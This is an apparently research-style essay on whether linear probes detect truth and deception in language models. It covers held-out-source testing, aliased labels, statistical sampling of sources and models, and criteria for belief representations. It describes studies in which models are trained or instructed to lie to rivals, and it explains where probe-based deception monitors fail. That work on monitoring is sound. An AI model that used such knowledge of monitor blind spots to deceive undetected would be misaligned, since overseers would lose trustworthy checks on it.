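A more direct way to test for a shared direction is to train on several sources and test on another. We could add a domain C to the example, in which only a third entry separates true from false. The probe trained on A and B has weights (1, 1, 0) and scores 0.5 on C. If all three domains shared a feature, the probe could succeed on C without being trained on it. Ying and colleagues' ten-domain probe was trained on examples from every domain, so its success could not distinguish a shared feature from separate features for each domain.

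Success on a source left out of training is stronger evidence for a shared direction than failure is against one. When sources have both shared and source-specific features, a probe may rely on the source-specific ones because they fit the training data better. It could then fail on the held-out source even though a direction that works for every source exists. The researcher would have to reduce the influence of the source-specific features, for instance by adding more sources or removing known cues, and try again.

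### Removing a cue from the training data

Von Klinski and colleagues took the second approach with obedience. They trained their own lie detector on much the same data as an earlier one that had failed their test of obedience, but added a third topic and questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. That instruction makes the true answer both disobedient and improbable.

The new detector passed that test and did better on the role-playing characters, which suggests that the cue had caused some of the earlier detector's errors. The improvement also shows that a direction that works better on the new source was already available.

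Different probes can pick up different cues. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues gave the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more probable than the right one. The probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.399, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000. Yet both scored well below chance on the obedience test. Researchers therefore have to test for each suspected cue separately.

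### Aliased labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that aliased labels can make a truth probe score far below chance on a model that has learned to deceive, so such a score doesn't establish that the model is hiding the truth or has stopped representing it. The paper uses a game in which the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then introduces himself as an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

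With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one a probe trained only on allies learns. With rivals the two are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 1 − a.

Jayabahu compared probes trained on allies only with probes trained on both allies and rivals. The table gives their AUROCs for the true bit on held-out rival trials, computed from the same final-layer activations. "Rewarded" means the model learned the game by reinforcement learning.

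| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same bit | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same bit | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The result for Gemma is the average of three training runs. The activations still contain the truth bit despite the AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, since another probe on the same activations recovers it perfectly. The failed probe's scores also contain this information, because reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.994.

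The last two rows show that a probe can succeed despite aliasing. The ally-trained probes in those rows had the same ambiguous labels, but they ranked the rival trials largely by truth. Only trials where the two labels differ can show which label a probe follows.

The probes trained on both roles can't simply be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. If each of these is coded as +1 or −1, with +1 for an ally, then

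truth = prescribed answer × role

and no weighted sum of the answer and the role equals their product. The activations must contain something more, which may be the bit itself.

### Limits of the aliasing study

Besides having less ambiguous labels, the probes trained on both roles had about 700 examples instead of 350, including labelled lies to rivals. Jayabahu did not compare the probes using equal numbers of examples, so the study shows that the true bit is still readable but not how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying would also not have such labelled lies to train on.

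The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, probes trained on both roles were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model learned through rewards to deceive rivals reliably about a bit it had to infer, so the most striking result applies only to stated bits.

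Steering gave little sign that the Gemma model used the recovered direction. In the version that always lied to rivals, adding this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The study shows that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that a model no longer represents the truth, but it does not show that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported.

### Refitted and frozen probes

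Researchers often compare conditions, such as different prompts or stages of training, by fitting a new probe for each one. A change in the score may then come from the model or from the new probe. A frozen probe, which is fitted once and used in every condition, removes that ambiguity.

Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. A single frozen probe from another version of the instruction had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rivals for all 14. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the low scores alone would suggest that some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the ordinary check on held-out data from the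 training condition did not reveal that they would disagree on rivals.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, also found that the fitted direction depends heavily on the prompt. The study examined directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Each direction is the difference between the average activations for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in all 36 combinations, using the same tasks with each pair. Directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

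The choice of prompts even changed whether larger models scored higher. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score was 0.94 with one pair of prompts and −0.82 with another. The choice of prompts also mattered when Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B in different ways. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each accounted for less than 3%.

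Refitting a probe can reveal information that a frozen probe misses. Jayabahu trained probes on both roles with a stated bit, then applied them unchanged when the rewarded Gemma model had to infer the bit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The old direction therefore did not carry over to the inferred bit, but the bit was still linearly readable. A researcher who reported only the frozen score could easily have concluded that the model no longer represented the bit.

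## How many sources a general claim needs

Suppose the experimenter tests her truth probe on five held-out sources and gets AUROCs of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.55, an average of 0.81. With 1,000 statements per source, she knows the average for these five to within about 0.01. But she wants to make a claim about truth, which applies in far more than five settings. For that claim, her five sources are a small sample, however many statements each contains.

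### Clark and the forty words

Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments on words. Suppose 50 people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the difference is consistent across the 50 people, new people will probably show it for the same 40 words. It doesn't follow that people recognise nouns in general faster than verbs, because a few of these nouns may be unusually short or common. In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called this inference the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is fixed if the experiment includes every case that the claim covers, and random if it includes only a sample of them. Researchers were treating people as random but words as fixed, although their claims covered other words too.

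Clark's remedy combined two tests, one of whether the effect is consistent across people (F₁) and one of whether it is consistent across words (F₂):

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

With F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 5, min F′ is 3.3. The significance threshold in this example is about 4, so F₁ and F₂ are each significant but min F′ is not. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, either test alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when words differ little from one another.

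Schuurman (2011) summarises a later objection by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters often match their nouns and verbs on properties such as length. Careful matching removes most of the bias, and the test across people is then enough. Matching the true and false statements within a source in the same way makes that source's score more trustworthy, but the experimenter still has only one source.

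### Twenty faces and three shapes

Brain imaging researchers made the same mistake decades later. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 randomly chosen experiments and judged that researchers should have treated the stimuli as a sample in 63 of them. They knew of no study with new fMRI results in which researchers had treated both people and stimuli as samples.

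Westfall and colleagues reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes, with a z of 26 (the estimated difference divided by its uncertainty). When the researchers let each picture have its own effect, z fell to 2.8. For angry versus fearful faces, it fell from 3.3 to 0.7. The estimated responses were about the same in both analyses, but the uncertainty was much larger in the second.

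The fusiform face area, a brain region known for its response to faces, had a z of 31 in the standard analysis and no significant preference for faces in the new one. Its responses vary so much from face to face that 20 faces are too few to establish its average response. The dataset is therefore too small to show whether the region prefers faces.

The new analysis lowers z less when a study uses more stimuli. In one task, the experimenters chose arithmetic problems from a pool of over 7,000, and the average z fell by only 4%. In another, nearly everyone heard the same six stories, and the average z fell by 45%. Adding subjects doesn't have this effect. Westfall and colleagues note that with very few stimuli, a significant result may be impossible even with thousands of subjects.

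### More items or more sources

The same reasoning applies to a probe if sources take the place of stimuli. Write its score on source j as

score_j = μ + a_j + e_j

where μ is the average over all the sources the claim covers, a_j is how much easier or harder source j is than average, and e_j is the error from testing on only n items. If a_j has variance s² and single items have variance i², then e_j has variance i²/n. Averaging over k independent sources divides both variances by k:

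variance of the mean = s²/k + i²/(kn)

More items per source reduce the second term and leave the first as it was. The table shows the standard error of the mean, which is the square root of this variance, for s = 0.17 and i = 0.5. The value of i is the largest possible for accuracy, so the example exaggerates the benefit of more items. (For AUROC the formula is approximate.)

| Sources | Items per source | Total items | Standard error |
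|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.025 |

With five sources, increasing the number of items from 500 to half a million barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 500 items over 50 sources cuts it by more than half.

### An interval from five scores

The experimenter can estimate the spread from her five AUROCs. Their deviations from 0.81 give

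variance = (0.14² + 0.12² + 0.09² + 0.09² + 0.26²) / 4 ≈ 0.0295

so the standard deviation is 0.172 and the standard error of the mean is 0.172/√5 ≈ 0.077. Because she is estimating the spread from only five scores, she multiplies the standard error by 2.78, from the t-distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval is 0.81 ± 0.21, which runs from 0.60 to the ceiling of 1. With 1,000 items per source, sampling of items accounts for less than 1% of the variance she measured, so collecting more of them would leave the interval practically unchanged.

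This interval is for the average source. Someone who plans to use the probe on one new source needs a wider one, because that source may be unusually hard:

0.81 ± 2.78 × 0.172 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.81 ± 0.52

The lower end is 0.29, far below chance. A thousand sources would give a precise estimate of the average, but the margin for the next source would still be about 0.34 if sources really vary this much.

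If s is 0.17, she needs about 14 sources to know the average to within 0.10, and about 47 to know it to within 0.05. But five scores give only a rough estimate of s, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.49, so she can't plan the study with any precision. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* has a similar difficulty. It treated films as a random factor and found that most of the links between brain activity and behaviour were specific to particular films, but it had only eight films from which to estimate how much films differ.

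A concept claim is about every setting in which the concept applies, so she might prefer to ask how often the probe fails. Suppose she decides beforehand that an AUROC above 0.9 is a success, and that the probe fails on a fraction f of all sources. The chance that it succeeds on k random sources in a row is (1 − f)^k. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that an unbroken run of successes leaves plausible:

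| Successes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Few probing studies use close to the number of sources in the last row. Yoo and Skapars tested deception probes on three target datasets, two of which come from the same insider-trading scenario. Natarajan and colleagues used ten, and their original probe averaged 0.689 across them. The gap between that probe's lowest and highest scores alone implies an interval around the average at least as wide as 0.59 to 0.79.

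### Sampled or merely available

All of these calculations assume that the sources are a random sample from the settings the claim covers. Probing researchers almost never have such a sample, because they use datasets that already exist, and a dataset is more likely to exist if its labels were easy to assign. If clear-cut statements are also easier for a probe, the true average is lower than the measured one, and the interval doesn't account for this. A researcher who picks sources on which her probe might fail has the opposite bias, so her successes are stronger evidence for the claim than these calculations indicate.

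Westfall and colleagues call stimuli random whenever others could have served the purpose equally well, so choosing stimuli carefully doesn't make them a fixed factor. Their example of a fixed factor is a study of single-digit numbers that uses every one of them. Sources would be fixed for a company that wants to sort messages from five particular websites and nowhere else.

The sources also have to be independent, and in deception research they often aren't. Yoo and Skapars, Natarajan et al., and Ying et al. all took test scenarios from the collection that Goldowsky-Dill et al. used, so agreement between the three studies partly reflects their shared data.

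The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a less serious problem. The curve fits badly, since it gives an upper limit of 1.02 and AUROCs cannot exceed 1. Averaging the log-odds of the five scores and converting back gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.96, though for a slightly different kind of average. Only the lower limit matters for the claim, and it hardly changes.

### Does the population exist?

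Yarkoni, who co-wrote the fMRI reanalysis, extended the argument to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random factor, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even though they clearly intend their conclusions to apply to other stimuli, tasks and sites. Yarkoni argues that this increases false positives and leads researchers to make sweeping verbal claims that their statistics don't support.

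A reply, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), rejects the diagnosis. It argues that Yarkoni's proposal cannot work for psychological concepts, because nobody can define the set of all possible ways to measure such a concept, and because a concept is more than its measurements. It recommends the established approaches of confirming a theory or trying to falsify it.

The objection about undefined sets also applies to truth. Nobody can list every setting in which a statement can be true, so nobody can sample those settings at random. This is a bigger problem for the general claim than for the calculation, because without a defined population a researcher has even less reason to treat an average over five convenient datasets as the score for truth in general. She could instead define a narrower population, such as all the question-answering datasets in one public archive, draw her test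 sources from it at random, and limit her claim to that population.

One clear failure refutes the claim that a probe works wherever truth applies, without any assumption about how the sources were sampled. In the example, the source with an AUROC of 0.55 therefore matters more than the average. Before counting this source as a failure, the researcher would have to check that its labels follow the same rule and that a new probe trained on it can predict them.

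### Leaving each source out in turn

An experimenter with ten labelled sources can use every source for both training and testing. In leave-one-source-out testing, she holds out each source in turn and trains a probe on the other nine. This gives her ten transfer scores, and each probe still has varied training data.

Linear probes need little compute, because she computes the activations once and reuses them. She has to fit many more probes if she also chooses the layer properly, using only the nine training sources each time. With 80 layers, and each of the nine sources left out in turn to make the choice, she fits 10 × 9 × 80 = 7,200 probes before the ten final ones. Collecting and labelling ten sources is still likely to take far more work than fitting the probes.

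Any two of the ten probes share eight of their nine training sources, so their scores are not independent and the t-interval is only approximate. No single probe is tested on all ten sources, so the average score describes the training procedure rather than any one probe. If two sources have the same author or generator, leaving out only one keeps a very similar source in the training set. She should then leave out both together, which reduces k.

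Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained truth probes on more than 40 datasets and found that adding variety helped more than adding examples. Logistic regression did better on new data from familiar tasks, but a simpler probe, the difference of averages that Li and Kim used for grammar, had a slight advantage on entirely new tasks. Liu and colleagues had expected this advantage because the simpler probe does not optimise its weights and so is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

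On new tasks, the simpler probe beat both baselines on seven of eight test datasets. Training on forty datasets may well produce a better probe, but k is the number of test sources, which here is eight. If the eight were a random sample of tasks, the share of all tasks on which the probe would win could be anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. Liu and colleagues concluded that a universal truth direction "may indeed exist", which is about as strong a claim as eight tasks can support. Two years later, *Latent Undertow* used 29 test sources.

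### Models as a second sample

A claim about language models in general also treats the models as a sample. Neuroscientists have the same problem with people and stimuli, and Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, worked out how to generalise to new ones of both at once. Their method compares theories by how well they predict which stimuli evoke similar brain activity. If an experimenter repeated such a study with new people and new stimuli, the variance of the result would be approximately

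σ²_both = σ²_people + σ²_stimuli + σ²_noise

where the last term includes measurement noise and the peculiarities of how one person responds to one stimulus.

To estimate a variance from a single experiment, researchers often use a bootstrap, which means redrawing the data at random with replacement many times and measuring how much the result changes. The obvious approach here is to redraw both people and stimuli. Schütt and colleagues showed that this counts the noise three times, because redrawing the people already includes it once, redrawing the stimuli includes it again, and doing both adds it a third time. They correct for this by combining three bootstraps:

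corrected variance = 2(V_people + V_stimuli) − V_both

Suppose the true contributions are 1 for people, 4 for stimuli and 2 for noise, for a total of 7. The bootstraps give V_people = 3, V_stimuli = 6 and V_both = 11, and the formula gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. Without the correction, a researcher would be too cautious and might miss real differences.

For probes, models take the place of people and sources the place of stimuli. If a study scores m models on the same k sources, the variance of the overall average is about

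v²/m + s²/k + r²/(mk)

where v² is the variance between models and r² covers whatever is specific to one model on one source. Each model needs its own probe, so the claim is about a recipe for making probes. With one model, a researcher cannot estimate v² at all. Two are barely better, because the t-multiplier is then 12.7. If two models' average scores differ by just 0.05, the interval over models is 0.32 wide on each side of the mean.

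The population of models is as hard to define as the population of sources. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers study particular models, want conclusions about models in general, and have no principles for deciding which findings carry over. Trott proposes separating five respects in which two models might share a mechanism:

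- function, meaning what a component does
- position, such as the layer it is in
- development, meaning when it appears during training
- relations to other components
- configuration, such as the region of activation space it occupies.

Trott used attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, as a test case. The study looked for heads that attend mainly to the preceding token, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same training data but different random starting weights. At every size, the heads emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training, and their growth over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their position was less consistent, and at the smallest size they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the run.

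Trott studied a simple mechanism in nearly identical models, and measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the output. Still, the results suggest that probing claims should be just as specific. "Truth is linearly readable" is closest to a claim about function and might hold in models where "truth is most readable in layer 20" does not. A probing recipe is more likely to work on other models if it gives a rule for choosing the layer than if it names one.

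Trott also notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers build them for their own research or commercial purposes. Many are closely related. The 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie all came from two versions of Qwen, so they are closer to a sample of one than of 13 for a claim about language models in general.

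## From generalisation to representation

Suppose the experimenter draws 59 sources at random from a population she has defined, and her truth probe succeeds on all of them. She can say that it probably fails on fewer than 5% of such sources, but this is a claim about the probe. To conclude that the model represents truth, she needs an argument like this one:

1. The probe transfers across varied sources.
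2. The best explanation is that the activations have a feature in common across those sources.
3. This feature tracks truth rather than something that always accompanies truth.
4. The model uses the feature to produce its output.
5. Therefore, the model represents truth.

### Objections to the premises

She can test transfer only on statements she can label. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that this rules out much of philosophy and economics, most forecasts, and claims such as "humans have free will". Her 59 sources may differ in topic, author and wording but still contain only settled facts, so the probe could fail on every open question without her knowing.

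She can partly check this without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 to both "the number is even" and "the number is odd", something is wrong with it, whatever the answer is. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would pass too.

Inferring a common feature has a different weakness. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* argues that decoding can succeed even if the brain and the experimenter use different coding schemes, as long as one maps systematically onto the other. In a simulation, the researchers decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features.

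Three binary digits are enough to see why. Suppose a system stores the numbers 0 to 7 in binary, so that 3 is (0, 1, 1) and 4 is (1, 0, 0). A linear probe can recover the number exactly:

number = 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃

Training on 0, 1, 2 and 4 is enough to determine these weights, and the probe then decodes the held-out numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 correctly. It does so even though the system has only three switches and nothing in it grows steadily with the number.

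The premise still holds despite this objection if she reads it modestly. The digits carry the number in the same way every time, and a common feature doesn't have to mean more than that. "The model has a truth direction" is a stronger claim because it describes the format of the code, which transfer alone can't establish.

A feature common to all the sources may still track something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. One example from Herrmann and Levinstein is acceptance by the scientific community, which is hard to separate from truth because researchers rely on accepted science to label their statements. Harding allows that when two properties are correlated, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

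An experimenter can design tests that separate truth from some of the properties that usually accompany it, such as being accepted by scientists. For example, she could tell the model the colour of a box on her desk and then test the probe on "The box is red" and "The box is blue". If the probe picks out the true statement, scientific acceptance can't explain the result, because scientists have no view about her box. The true statement also repeats the prompt, but a single feature that explained all the results would have to track "accepted by scientists or stated in the prompt", and truth is a simpler explanation. If she can't separate two candidates in any setting, she should name both.

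### Testing for use

To support the premise about use, the experimenter has to change the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions that carried a feature, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

Such a test can suggest that a model uses information when it doesn't. In an example of Harding's, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An experimenter removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But if the removal also damaged the model's analysis of the sentence structure, the result doesn't show that BERT was using information about number.

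A steering test can also miss a representation that the system uses. In the binary system, the smallest change that moves the probe's output from 3 to 4 turns (0, 1, 1) into about (0.19, 1.10, 1.05). If the rest of the system rounds each digit, it still gets 3, so steering fails even though the system relies on those digits for everything it does with numbers.

Something similar may have happened in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies errors on medical tasks. Adding a fixed direction to the activations did not correct the errors, but erasing the decodable information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and the damage was specific to that direction. An experimenter who tried only steering would have concluded that the model did not use the information. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) cites a study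 in which a common steering method became less effective as models grew, so a failure to steer a large model is particularly weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

These problems are reasons to improve the experiments, not to abandon the premise. Experimenters can both add and remove the feature, compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size, and use other probes to check that unrelated information is intact.

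### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal representation of truth is enough like a belief to deserve the name. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings, so Herrmann and Levinstein look inside it instead. They propose four standards:

| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer |
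| Coherence | The readings fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works in different subject areas |
| Use | The model draws on the representation as it would on a belief |

Transfer tests measure uniformity, which requires the same decoder to work throughout. A representation fails this requirement if truth lies along one direction but the sign of that direction flips from one subject to another. A probe with an AUROC of 0.05 on chemistry therefore counts against uniformity, even though reversing its scores would give 0.95.

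All four standards come in degrees. At one extreme, a single direction at one layer would represent truth for every sentence, and at the other, no direction would be consistent even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between. A probe's transfer scores show roughly where a given model falls.

Uniformity also depends on the available tools. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark that probes for more logically complex sentences work better at later layers. A probe fixed at one layer might fail on "A and B", while a method that chose the layer based on the sentence's structure might succeed on every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meaning that it makes the representation useful to researchers. But this means a better probing method could make a model more uniform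 without changing the model, which is awkward if uniformity is supposed to be a property of the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider no standard sufficient alone. A probe can be accurate because it tracks a property that correlates with truth, rather than truth itself, as their earlier experiments with negation suggested. Such a probe can also be coherent. "Believed by most Westerners" behaves much like truth when statements are negated or combined, so a probe for it could pass most consistency tests. If the property correlated with truth in every subject, the probe would also meet the standard of uniformity.

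It is hard to judge whether a model uses a representation because nobody knows the model's overall procedure. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to carry in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. In other cases it is less clear what to expect. For example, true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, but the deceptive model uses them differently.

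### Whether representation requires use

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents. Neuroscientists often defend it by pointing out that a linear classifier resembles what a downstream neuron could do. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

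Their best example is primary visual cortex, where neurons represent the orientation of lines. Classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of this region, although a typical voxel is much larger than the columns of neurons that encode orientation. Researchers disagree about whether the classifiers rely on uneven sampling of the columns, on biases across the whole visual map or on the edges of the stimulus. So a decoder can succeed in a region that represents the property while relying on a different signal. In another study, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex and 65% from a region known to specialise in motion.

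This argument applies only partly to AI models, because a probe reads the activations themselves instead of a blurred measurement of them. The point about greed still applies, even when the readout is linked to behaviour. For example, activity in primary visual cortex predicts whether people see a certain illusion, but Ritchie and colleagues doubt that the region represents anything so abstract. It may only influence the regions that do. They conclude that decoding results need further evidence that the decoder is reading what the brain represents.

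Harding's test of use, which reduces the information about a property and checks whether the output gets worse, has an exact form. Let h be an activation, a(h) the activation after an intervention, and g a probe for property Z. The intervention has to satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in the probe's prediction. For a probe that is 95% sure that a statement is true, H is 0.29 bits, and at 50% it is 1 bit. The inequality has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, because nobody knows how those layers decode the information. Probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before.

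No experiment can fully meet these conditions. Harding suggests training several probes for Z and controlling for a finite list of other properties, and accepts that representation then becomes a matter of degree. She also describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes older, less demanding theories, on which representing something is largely a matter of carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On these theories, probes give direct evidence of what a model represents. But without some further condition, too much would count as representation, since a language model's activations carry nearly all the information in its input, even before training.

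For monitoring, though, the question of representation may not matter. Ritchie and colleagues mention brain–machine interfaces, which decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The engineers need a decoder that works, and they make no claim about what the brain represents. Likewise, someone who wants to flag deceptive replies needs only a probe that transfers reliably.

Evidence that the model uses a feature would still help her. If the model needs the feature to deceive in a particular way, the feature should be present whenever it deceives in that way. A feature that is only a by-product could disappear after the next round of training while the deception continued. Explanations of the model's behaviour depend much more directly on use. For example, "It answered wrongly because it represented the statement as true" is false if the representation played no part in the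 answer.

### *The Trilemma of Truth*

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, combine several of these ideas into five criteria for truth probes:

| Criterion | A probe passes if |
|---|---|
| Correlation | It classifies new statements from its training dataset correctly |
| Generalisation | It also works on datasets from other subjects |
| Selectivity | It doesn't label statements true or false when they are neither |
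| Manipulation | Moving activations along its direction changes the output predictably |
| Locality | The change mainly affects words that bear on the truth of the statement |

Coherence is missing, although they plan to add a test of whether a model that accepts two statements also accepts their conjunction.

They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on affirmative and negated statements about cities, drugs and the meanings of words. They also invented names to make statements that are neither true nor false for the model, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their method, sAwMIL, trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combines the results. It looks for informative tokens throughout a statement instead of reading only the last one.

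They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (cs − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²))

Here s is the total number of predictions, c is the number that are correct, pₖ is the number of times the probe predicts class k, and tₖ is the number of statements in that class. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. If each of three classes has 100 statements and the probe predicts each class 100 times, 240 correct predictions give an MCC of 0.70. The table gives sAwMIL's average across the 16 models.

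| Training data | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The probe trained on drugs did better on cities than on drugs, so the city statements are probably easier. On drugs, the probe trained on words came within 0.07 of the one trained on drugs, which is good transfer. However, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the best layer for each test dataset, which raises the scores and means the datasets are not strictly held out. They also invented the names in all three datasets by the same method, so a probe that detects unfamiliar words could identify many of the "neither" statements in each one.

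To test manipulation and locality, they stopped each statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and moved the activation along the probe's direction, first one way (+) and then the other (−). They measured the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length:

effect = (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the correct ending) − (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the random ending)

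A direction that shifted all words equally would have an effect of zero. They standardised the effects, ignored their signs and pooled them over 48 combinations of model and dataset. These are the results for the larger of two shifts:

| Probe | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.19) | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine, last token | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40) | 34 of 48 |
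| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.49) | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.44 (0.36 to 0.52) | 41 of 48 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that only sAwMIL finds directions that are robust, transferable and causally relevant. The causal claim is weaker than it sounds. They ignored the sign of the effect, so a push towards "true" that made the correct ending less likely would count as a success. They also intervened before the statement had a truth value, so the test shows that the direction affects which word comes next, but not that the model uses it to assess a finished statement.

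They also found that the directions for true and false are not exact opposites, and inferred that models don't encode truth and falsehood along a single axis. But the third class could produce this result. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, which are exact opposites, and (0, 2) for the rest. If each probe's direction is the average for its own class minus the mean of the other two averages, the directions are (1.5, −1) for true and (−1.5, −1) for false. Their cosine similarity is −0.38, whereas exact opposites would have −1.

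### A feature that transfers everywhere but changes nothing

A probe might read truth correctly in every source from a feature that the experimenter can remove without affecting the output. Accounts of representation disagree about whether the model would then represent truth. It would if carrying information is enough, but not on Harding's criteria or the functional definition that Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) use for the brain. The feature could meet three of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards very well and fail the fourth, which would make it less like a belief. The probe would still be useful to someone building a monitor.

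Real cases come close to this. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in two small models, the features behind a probe's score were largely different from those that drive the model's text. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own yes/no answers about which of two things causes the other, and finds that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in those answers. The information might still affect a longer answer.

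The effect of removing features also depends on how they are chosen. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing features chosen partly by how active they were flipped 17.6% of the model's answers, nearly three times the rate for features chosen only by their weight in the probe.

A model may also use a feature at one layer but not at another. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was informative at every layer from 0 to 15, but that intervening along the same axis had its largest effect at layer 5. An experimenter who intervened only at layer 12 might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the feature.

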